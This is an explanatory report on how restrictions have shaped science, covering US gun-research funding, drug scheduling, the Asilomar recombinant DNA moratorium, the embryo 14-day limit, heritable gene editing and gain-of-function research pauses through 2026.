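Some estimates of the damage are much larger. Giffords, a gun-control group, cites a 2017 study by Stark and Shah, which found that gun research received less than 2 percent of the federal funding expected from the number of gun deaths and produced 4.5 percent of the expected papers. The study compared guns with other causes of death, so it shows that the field was small but not how much the amendment shrank it.

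The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Department of Justice, kept funding gun studies throughout. These only partly replaced research by health agencies because few of them dealt with suicide, which accounts for more than half of American gun deaths. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, found that 57 percent of the studies funded by health agencies dealt with suicide, compared with 7 percent of those funded by the institute.

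### Reopening the field

Clarifying the rule did little by itself to increase research. In January 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama directed the health agencies to sponsor research on gun violence and explained that the amendment allowed it. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* found only three NIH studies explicitly about gun injury in the period that followed. Congress still controlled the agencies' budgets and could penalize them as heavily as before.

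Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again* (2020) reports that dedicated money returned in December 2019, when President Trump signed a spending law with $25 million for CDC and NIH to share. From 2020 to 2022, NIH awarded about $100.5 million for research on preventing gun injuries and CDC awarded about $49 million. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that there were 86 percent more papers and 90 percent more registered clinical trials than in 2017–19.

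The new money can't explain most of the rise in papers. The field's share of publications was already growing by 20 percent a year, and three more years at that rate would have raised it by about 75 percent. This comparison is rough, because the two studies count papers differently. Grants awarded in 2021 or 2022 had also had little time to produce results. According to HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding*, 47 percent of all the papers since 1985 had no funding, and 38 percent had support from sources such as private foundations. The increase in trials is better evidence for the effect of federal money, because a trial is hard to run without a grant.

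The long gap also left researchers with data that *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* describes as "disordered and highly segmented" and useful only for narrow studies. Researchers who return to a neglected field may have to compile basic statistics before they can test any policy.

The funding is still insecure. The law for fiscal 2026 kept $12.5 million each for CDC and NIH, although both the president and the House had proposed no money for CDC's programme, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Layoffs had meanwhile removed an estimated three-quarters of the staff in CDC's violence prevention division, the University of Michigan's firearm injury institute reports. In July 2026, thirty years after the amendment, CDC (2026) announced plans for 12 new awards for research on preventing gun injuries "without infringing on the rights of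 legal firearm owners".

### Cannabis and psychedelics

Drug laws restrict researchers more directly because they control the substance itself. In 1970, Congress created the current American system and put cannabis, LSD and psilocybin (the active compound in magic mushrooms) in Schedule I, the strictest category, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A drug can leave the category if scientists show that it has a medical use, but Schedule I status makes that evidence harder to obtain. Scientists who wanted to study these drugs also faced the registration and supply rules described earlier.

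In a 2013 article, the pharmacologist David Nutt and his co-authors Leslie King and David Nichols argued that these controls and similar ones abroad had made it difficult, and in many cases almost impossible, to study how the drugs work or whether they could treat depression and post-traumatic stress. All three were experts in the field, but they also had a stake in the question. The British government had dismissed Nutt as its chief drugs adviser in 2009 after he criticised its policy. Their article makes a good case that the controls hinder research, but it doesn't measure how many studies they prevented.

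Kempner's interviews suggest that a more lenient drug schedule would remove only some of the obstacles to research. The drug and alcohol researchers she spoke to complained mainly about politics. They said studies of "harm reduction", which tries to make drug use less dangerous without necessarily ending it, were hard to fund because the studies appeared to condone drug use. Scientists also avoided studying moderate drinking by alcoholics, even though alcohol is legal.

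### Avoidance that a rule intends

Defenders of restrictions can reply that rules are meant to make people avoid some research. Deborah Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, told the Associated Press that a profession needs norms and some self-regulation, though it shouldn't make people afraid to do legitimate work. Most of Kempner's 41 scientists accepted some limits. Twenty-three agreed that society has the right to restrict what scientists study, and 36 agreed that a journal should reject a paper if its data came from unethical methods. One neuroscientist said that discussions with animal rights activists had changed how he did his research, and that their campaigns had made scientists everywhere more careful with animals.

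This reply is convincing when the abandoned work is what the rule was meant to stop. It is weaker when the people who made or applied the rule say they would have allowed the work. NIH judged every grant on the 2003 list to be scientifically sound, so scientists who then dropped similar studies were avoiding research that the agency was willing to fund. In 2018 Congress stated that the Dickey Amendment did not prohibit research on gun violence. A defender could still argue that scientists should keep some distance from a dangerous subject, because a few forbidden projects would otherwise slip through. Whether stopping one forbidden study justifies losing nine lawful ones depends on how much harm the forbidden study could do. That case is easier to make for research on a pandemic virus than for a survey about condoms.

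Even a perfect survey of working scientists would miss some of the research that people avoid. Kempner's respondents could describe only ideas they had considered and rejected. A student might hear what happened to the researcher who studied moderate drinking and choose another subject. That student would not appear in a survey of alcohol researchers, and might not remember the story as the reason for the choice.

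## Limits set by scientists: recombinant DNA and human embryos

Governments, churches and hostile politicians imposed most of the limits described so far. In July 1974, scientists proposed one themselves. A group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to join them in stopping some of their most promising experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. Biologists have since set limits on work with human embryos too, with less consistent results.

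### The 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His graduate student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the joined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, Robert Pollack, an instructor, phoned Berg to object because he feared that the bacteria might infect people and carry tumour genes with them. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment in the autumn.

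Two years later the technique became much easier. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces cut with it will join. They combined two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. After Boyer described this at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

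The letter that Berg's committee published in July 1974 asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The committee asked scientists to "carefully weigh" experiments that put other animal DNA into plasmids, but did not ask them to stop. It also asked NIH to set up a safety advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The moratorium therefore covered only part of the field, and scientists knew roughly when they would reconsider it.

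Stern (1995) notes in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that scientists made great progress in related research during these years, both in reading DNA and in building genes from chemicals. The moratorium may have given some of them more time for this work, but it can't explain most of the progress. For example, the artificial gene that Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory announced in 1976 had taken nine years.

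### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had very little evidence about the risks, partly because they had deferred the experiments that could have provided it. Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might have to pay if an experiment made someone ill. According to Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own.

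The next morning they voted to resume the research with safeguards and to keep deferring some experiments. Only four or five people opposed the final statement. One was James Watson, who had served on Berg's committee but now wanted to end the moratorium without such detailed restrictions.

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules almost immediately, and NIH issued full guidelines in summer 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level (P1 to P4) and a biological containment level (EK1 to EK3). The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the levels.

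| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | A laboratory kept at lower air pressure than its surroundings |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human gut |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
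| EK3 | A weakened strain whose safety scientists had checked by feeding it to animals |

In 1977 scientists at a meeting in Falmouth concluded that the standard strain was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. It then loosened them quickly and by about 1982 had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

### Compliance and breaches

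Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, reports no known violation of the voluntary moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a scientist could have broken the moratorium in secret. But scientists had little to gain from results they couldn't publish, and rivals in such a competitive field would have been quick to expose anyone who cheated.

The first recorded breach of the federal guidelines came in early 1977. Axel Ullrich and Peter Seeburg, two young researchers at UCSF, copied the rat genes for insulin and growth hormone using a new plasmid that NIH's committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. They apparently didn't realise that it needed certification too. Cook-Deegan gives two dates for when Ullrich learned of the mistake, 4 February and 1 March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work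 with a certified plasmid, which turned out to be less safe than the first. His laboratory directors announced the success in May without mentioning the first attempt, which a journalist revealed in September.

The other recorded breach was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The guidelines still applied abroad because they covered any molecules made with federal money, and he had also broken rules on human experiments. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For the next three years he had to show the investigators' report to anyone reviewing his applications for NIH money.

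Cook-Deegan thinks scientists complied at first because they were afraid of the hazards, and later because a breach could have turned the public against the whole field. They also complied because NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its support. Companies had no NIH grants to lose, but generally followed the guidelines voluntarily.

### The race to make human insulin

By 1978 three groups were trying to get bacteria to make human insulin. Drug companies were still extracting insulin from cattle and pigs, so making it in bacteria had obvious commercial value. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard and a group at UCSF both planned to copy the human gene from natural genetic material. The NIH guidelines required a P4 laboratory for this work, and most of the few that existed belonged to military germ warfare centres.

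Gilbert's team flew to England with its materials and spent a month at Porton Down, a military research centre. *The Harvard Crimson* reported in *Sorry It Sort of Leaked* (1978) that the experiment was possible only in Britain, because the rules there were less strict. The laboratory still took strict precautions. In an interview for the DNA Learning Center, Gilbert remembered showering on the way in and out, changing all his clothes and having gas masks at hand. The experiment failed because the team had contaminated its material before leaving home. Ullrich went to a laboratory in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, where the rules were slightly looser. His attempt also failed, partly because of contamination on the journey.

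The third group worked for Genentech, which Boyer had founded in 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson. Its chemists built the insulin gene from its chemical components instead of copying it from human cells. The NIH guidelines did not cover genes made this way, so Genentech needed only minimal precautions and could do its part of the work in a rented warehouse. Its scientists and their partners at the City of Hope medical centre produced human insulin in bacteria on 24 August 1978. Harvard's own P3 laboratory opened that Halloween, Gil (1978) reported in *A Scientific Race*, but it would not have been secure enough for the human gene.

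The race therefore involved two kinds of displacement: the university teams took their work abroad, and Genentech switched to another method. Neither move clearly increased the danger. Porton Down offered the level of containment that the American guidelines required. The guidelines were meant to guard against unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA, and a gene that chemists had built letter by letter contained none. In this respect the guidelines encouraged a safer substitute, though possibly by accident.

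It is less clear how much the guidelines influenced Genentech's choice. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Boyer turned to synthetic genes to avoid regulatory obstacles, after seeing breaches derail other projects. Stern shows that the method also suited a company, because a synthetic gene was useful mainly for making the product. The universities preferred to copy the natural gene because it could teach biologists how cells control their genes. Genentech might well have chosen the synthetic gene even without the guidelines. Stern also doubts that the university teams lost much because of them. Success at Porton Down would at best have brought Gilbert level with Genentech, and his method was much further from a marketable product.

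### The city that paused research for six months

Harvard's plan to build its P3 laboratory alarmed some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts. On 7 July 1976, after two crowded public hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

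The council also appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom had done biological research. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician. Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. It unanimously recommended allowing the research under a version of the NIH guidelines. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that in early 1977 the council wrote these recommendations into law and rejected Mayor Alfred Vellucci's proposal to ban the research completely.

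The moratorium itself probably did Harvard little harm because the university did not yet have a P3 laboratory, though the dispute may have delayed the construction of one. The short time limit forced the council to decide, and the review board gave it a credible reason to let the work resume.

### A model of restraint or an expensive false alarm?

None of the disasters that scientists discussed at Asilomar has happened, and recombinant DNA became a basic tool of biology. People who admire the moratorium argue that nobody could have known this in 1974, as does LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He also thinks the scientists earned public trust by raising the alarm themselves. In the late 1970s members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

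Critics think the scientists frightened the public and themselves for no good reason. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who helped write the guidelines, called the dangers "imaginary". Fredrickson gives a mixed verdict in his memoir, writing that the Asilomar rules "severely limited experimentation and paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. This is the personal judgment of someone who helped to run the system. If it is roughly right, the moratorium caused only a small part of the delay, since it lasted about seven months and covered two types of experiment. Most of the delay came from guidelines that stayed strict after the evidence had changed. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, was complaining that NIH was relaxing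 them too slowly. Walters blames the lack of a clear procedure for revising them.

The most convincing view is therefore that the moratorium was a reasonable precaution but the guidelines lasted too long. The moratorium gave scientists time to agree on containment but did little to measure the risk. Most of the reassuring evidence came from later work.

Another criticism is that molecular biologists had too much control over the decision. The activist group Science for the People sent the Asilomar conference an open letter asking it to continue the moratorium until the public could take part. The conference also dealt almost entirely with safety, and set aside whether people should change the genes of plants, animals or their own children.

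### Fifty years later

A conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" met at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the first meeting there. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the single safety problem of the first meeting with the five themes of the second, which included biological weapons, AI and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The participants drafted 27 separate statements on how to govern biotechnology, which they called "entreaties", instead of issuing a joint verdict or calling for one overall moratorium. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, at least 30 participants had to sign each statement as authors or supporters. This was a much weaker form of agreement than the 1975 vote, in which nearly everyone in the room backed one set of rules.

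The organisers invited a wider range of people this time, including Indigenous organisations. But critics objected to scientists regulating themselves, and GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) describes an open statement that challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy.

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines that grew out of the original conference. The new policy, described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all research on biological hazards to human health, including unmodified natural pathogens, at any institution that receives NIH money. NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules (2026) shows that oversight of low-risk work would become lighter. A single member of a university's biosafety committee could approve experiments with genetically modified microbes from the lowest risk group. Under the current guidelines,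 the full committee must review any of these experiments that require its approval. Institutions would have to publish all their accident reports online. NIH would still decide on first requests to study the most dangerous microbes under weaker containment.

The proposal gives more weight to how hazardous an organism is than to whether someone has recombined its DNA. There was evidence by the late 1970s that recombining DNA posed little danger in itself, so this part of the change has taken almost fifty years. The public could comment until 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

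### The 14-day limit on human embryos

Scientists also agreed not to grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, a limit that seemed even more successful than the recombinant DNA moratorium. The US Ethics Advisory Board suggested it in 1979, and a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984. Britain made it law in 1990, and the limit was eventually law in about a dozen countries. Elsewhere, many scientists followed it as a professional rule.

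At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears in the embryo and marks where the body's head and tail will be. The embryo can no longer split into twins after this, so some people regard it as the point at which a distinct individual exists. Others chose the 14-day limit mainly because it was a clear compromise. Inspectors could check it by counting days, and scientists could study early development and infertility treatment without the public fearing that they would keep embryos indefinitely.

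For more than 35 years the limit had almost no effect on research, because scientists could rarely keep an embryo alive for much more than a week. In 2016, teams in New York and Cambridge, England, grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments because of the limit, which shows that it did restrain people who could otherwise have tried to continue. Some scientists and ethicists immediately proposed revising it.

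In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited experiments. It asked countries to hold public discussions, and recommended case-by-case review wherever the law and public opinion allowed the work. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator did the same. Supporters say studying the third and fourth weeks could explain many miscarriages and birth defects. Scientists can seldom study this period without growing embryos in the lab, since tissue from terminated pregnancies is usually older.

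The long record of compliance before 2016 is therefore weak evidence that scientists will respect a limit when it prevents research they want to do. The main professional society withdrew its prohibition only five years after the limit began to restrict research, though national laws stayed in place. Opponents of extending the limit see this as evidence that scientists accept moral boundaries only until they become inconvenient. Supporters reply that Warnock's committee chose a compromise for the science of its day, and that asking for a public decision is different from breaking a rule. The timing is consistent with both views, but the scientists did ask before going further.

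Some research moved to substitutes for human embryos. In 2019 two teams in China reported growing monkey embryos for up to 20 days. In 2023 a laboratory in Israel used stem cells, without sperm or eggs, to make structures that resembled a 14-day human embryo. Many laws written for embryos do not clearly cover such models. Scientists also made them for other reasons, including the scarcity of donated embryos, so the limits on embryo research explain only part of this work. In 2025 the ISSCR set a limit for the models as well, forbidding scientists to grow one to the point where it might survive as a baby.

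### Heritable gene editing

Changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm can pass to later generations. Cook-Deegan found in 1997 that every country with an explicit policy on such changes restricted them, but in different ways. Germany made them a crime. In the United States, NIH's committee said only that it would not "at present" consider proposals for them, which let it change its mind without a new law.

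Cook-Deegan also foresaw that strict bans on heritable changes could block treatments legislators had not considered. Some women carry faults in their mitochondria, small structures with their own genes that a child inherits only from the mother. A doctor can move the nucleus of such a woman's egg into a donor's egg, so her child inherits healthy mitochondria. The German law probably made this a crime. Britain legalised the treatment in 2015, and doctors there reported the first eight births in 2025. A doctor from New York, where federal restrictions stood in the way, completed a similar procedure in Mexico in 2016.

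Editing the main genome of human embryos was mostly theoretical until 2012, when scientists described how to use CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers declared it irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until the method was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" for the particular use.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, disabling a gene called CCR5 to try to make them resistant to HIV. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant known to protect people, and doctors already had safer ways of preventing infection from the father, who had HIV. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the work. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had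 forged ethics documents, and convicted them of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China then added a specific offence for such work to its criminal law.

He had kept the births secret, but several American scientists had known something about his plans, and none had stopped him. A few months after his announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed a global moratorium on pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted others and established broad agreement at home. The proposal was closer to the 1974 letter than the open-ended condition of 2015 had been, but governments did not adopt it.

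By 2025 the pressure was coming from investors as well as scientists. In the United States, the company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent inherited disease, and another, Manhattan Genomics, had similar aims. Both described their work as research and said that editing would have to be proved safe before anyone used it to have a child. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of heritable editing, so a company that wanted to run one would have a strong reason to look abroad. In May 2025 three international and American organisations representing cell and gene therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly use edits that are not inherited to treat patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that field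 too.

### Why some limits have held better than others

The recombinant DNA moratorium began in a small research community. Most of the leading laboratories could send someone to Asilomar, and many of their scientists depended on the same funder. Embryo research is also fairly easy to supervise, because scientists need donated embryos and often a licence. Far more people could try heritable editing, since fertility clinics handle embryos every day and CRISPR is widely available. The unilateralist's curse implies that having more actors can raise the risk of a breach even if each one is more cautious. If 20 laboratories each had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking a limit, the risk of at least one breach would be 18 percent, but with 1,000 clinics at 0.1 percent each, it would be 63 percent.

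The rewards for breaking a limit also differ. In 1974 a scientist who ignored Berg's letter could expect little more than an early result and the anger of colleagues. The first breach and the trips abroad came a few years later, when fame, patents and a valuable drug were at stake. Growing an embryo for 15 days would bring scientific attention but nothing to sell, whereas heritable editing has potential customers. He Jiankui apparently expected acclaim for being first, and Cline may have had the same motive. Punishment can make breaking a limit less appealing, but He Jiankui's prison sentence in China did not prevent new companies from forming in the United States.

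People are also more likely to wait if they know how a limit can end. Berg's committee promised a meeting within months, and the Cambridge council set a date. Scientists who disliked the 14-day limit had a definite number they could ask legislators to change. No one has defined what would count as "broad societal consensus" on heritable editing, so a scientist who believes the method has become safe enough can't tell when, or whether, the limit will end.

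These explanations are hard to separate with so few cases, because the field with the most potential defectors also has the largest commercial rewards and the least definite end point. National law also matters, and it supports the 14-day limit in only some countries. Conditions for the 1974 moratorium were unusually favourable because a small group was asked to give up a few experiments for a few months, before there was much money to be made from them.

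## Government bans on enhancing pathogens and building mirror life

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers followed the example of the 1974 letter and announced a pause in some of their own experiments, which they meant to last 60 days. Over the next 14 years, the US government took over deciding which experiments to stop, and each closure covered more research than the one before.

| Closure | Scope | Exemptions | Duration and end |
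|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium, January 2012 | Experiments that could help H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals | Studies of strains found in nature | Lasted a year. The researchers ended it in January 2013 |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Federal money for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Tests of natural strains, and projects that NIH released individually | Lasted 38 months. Case-by-case review replaced it in December 2017 |
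| Executive order, May 2025 | Federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research on any pathogen | Exceptions that agencies reported to the White House | Still in force in mid-November 2026 |
| Funding ban, July 2026 | Federal money for work with any of seven outcomes that could seriously harm society | Purely computational work, and borderline projects that a review board clears | No end date. The government must review it at least every four years |

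### Bird flu and the first two pauses

The dispute began in 2011 with two studies that NIH had funded. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people.

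A federal advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the methods. It later reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in 2012. The moratorium therefore delayed follow-up experiments but not the results that had caused the alarm. When the researchers ended it, they said that laboratories should keep waiting if their government had not yet set its rules, which included laboratories in the United States and foreign ones that used American money. The US health department issued its rules a month later.

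In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these incidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they and the bird flu dispute led the White House to pause funding for enhancement research that October. The government stopped new grants and asked scientists who already had funding to pause their work voluntarily.

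The government used the pause to study the risks and benefits. In 2016 its biosecurity advisers proposed extra oversight for only a small subset of gain-of-function work, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. From December 2017 the health department reviewed individual proposals to enhance pathogens that could cause a pandemic. No other agency set up such a process. By early 2019 the department had approved flu projects in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, so their work was interrupted for longer than the official dates suggest.

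### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, one day before new Biden administration rules were due to take effect. He gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy, but the office took more than 14 months. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research.

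The United States Government's policy applies to research that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or better able to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
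- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and a loss of trade in an important crop. This second condition is the main limit on the policy's scope, because the first is very wide. Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules used a limited list of pathogens. The new definition of a biological agent covers any microbe that can harm a living thing.

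A single independent panel rules on borderline projects for the whole government. It should normally decide within 90 days, or within 30 in a public health emergency or where national security is at stake. It may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work raises no concern. A scientist whose funded project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition has to stop and report it within 24 hours.

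### Has the policy taken effect?

Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue their instructions, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still told researchers to watch for the guidance and showed the flagged projects as paused. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one section and 180 in another, which would move the deadline to January 2027. NIH has adopted the shorter period.

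A late start would prolong the pause on flagged projects, which lasts until both the instructions and the board are in place. The day before the deadline, NIH-funded scientists knew the penalties for prohibited work but still had no procedure for getting a borderline project cleared.

### How much harmless work did the pauses catch?

The best evidence comes from the 2014 pause, because officials later reviewed the projects they had stopped. The Congressional Research Service reports that NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. Nature counted slightly more in December 2017, reporting that NIH had halted 21 projects and later allowed 10 to resume, while eight on flu and three on MERS remained ineligible. Nearly half of the halted projects were thus ones that NIH decided it did not need to stop.

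Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, was one of the scientists who had to stop work. He wanted to develop a way to test treatments in mice for MERS, which kills about a third of the people known to have it. NIH let MERS studies of this kind resume within about two months, so the pause probably did them little lasting damage.

The 2025 suspension has lasted much longer. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science, about half of the 40 suspended projects involve tuberculosis. The disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. It is hard to see why so many of the suspended projects concern it, though drug-resistant strains are a serious problem and a project that risked creating one might deserve a closer look. Other suspended projects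 study the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses, and don't use pathogens directly. NIH has since paused at least several more studies.

The board has not ruled on the 40, so nobody can yet say what share of them was harmless. The delay does damage even if the board clears them all. NIH imposed the suspension in June 2025, so by mid-November 2026 it had lasted about 17 months. Some laboratory staff left the country after far shorter grant interruptions.

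The restrictions now also cover work that doesn't alter pathogens. In October 2026 NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers told *Science* that the ban conflicts with the network's purpose, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' notice *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Supporters of the ban can answer that people may get infected while collecting unknown viruses, and that Esvelt's argument against identifying pandemic viruses applies too.

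### What scientists say about the wording

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has argued for stricter control of this research for more than a decade. He told Science that the 2026 policy leaves so much uncertain that it could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general. Huxiu reports that both worry the vagueness will delay studies with almost no risk of causing disease.

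One difficulty with the policy is that scientists must distinguish between two levels of likelihood. It prohibits work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but work with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one can go to the board. The policy gives no figure for either, and Gronvall objects that researchers often can't predict a result, which is why they do the experiment. The policy is also unclear about benefits. According to a footnote, scientists should weigh the possible contribution to new medicines against the harm, but the prohibition has no exception for work whose benefits exceed the harm.

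The US government describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones, and says it is not meant to hinder basic or applied research. The older rules did overlap, and one board for all agencies should make decisions more consistent. But Lipsitch doubts the wording even though he wants tighter rules, so his doubts are harder to dismiss as self-interest than those of scientists who oppose the policy altogether.

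The American Society for Microbiology, which represents many of the affected scientists, said that shutting down these broad categories of research would "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training. He fears that scientists will conclude that the consequences of doing the research outweigh its value to public health.

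Penalties as heavy as the possible five-year loss of funding make scientists avoid even permitted work that comes close to breaking a rule. The board may reduce this effect by telling them before they start whether a project is allowed. But wrongly declaring a project safe could end a grant, while referring it to the board delays it by a few months. Cautious universities may therefore refer many harmless projects, and the board would take longer to decide if it had too many cases.

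So far, the evidence of a chilling effect among virologists consists mostly of such predictions. Baric's group made an earlier one in a 2015 paper on bat coronaviruses, warning that review panels might find similar studies too risky to pursue. The warning shows that leading scientists expected refusals, but not how many projects they abandoned as a result.

### The case for pausing

The argument for these closures is that the benefits of the research are uncertain and the worst outcome is a pandemic. GAO reviewed articles and reports, most of them from 2019 to 2024, and interviewed eight experts. It found that research on enhancing dangerous pathogens had improved knowledge of how they infect people and spread. It also found broad consensus that the research carries risks, but no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Seven of the 11 articles were commentaries,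 so the audit is better evidence of opinion than of measured benefits. Still, defenders of the research had had more than a decade since the bird flu dispute to find a convincing example of its benefits.

Supporters of enhancing pathogens argue that the main benefit is preparation. If scientists know which mutations help a virus spread, health authorities can look for them in nature and choose better strains for vaccines. Critics answer that universal vaccines, computer models and faster vaccine production could provide similar protection without anyone making a more dangerous virus. Some ethicists would allow the experiments only if no safer method could achieve the same result. The Congressional Research Service sets out both positions and notes that no one collects all the records of laboratory accidents in one place, which makes the risk hard to estimate.

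Two estimates of the risk differ by a factor of at least three million. In 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby calculated that one laboratory doing such work on flu for one year had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Accounting for how many people a pandemic might kill, they estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own laboratory would cause less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on past infections in American laboratories, while Fouchier gave much more weight to his laboratory's precautions.

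Even someone who mostly believes Fouchier has reason for concern. If there is a 1 percent chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 2,000 deaths is correct, and the risk is otherwise negligible, the expected toll is 20 deaths for each year that a laboratory does the work. A project would need substantial benefits to justify that, and the audit found no agreement that such benefits exist.

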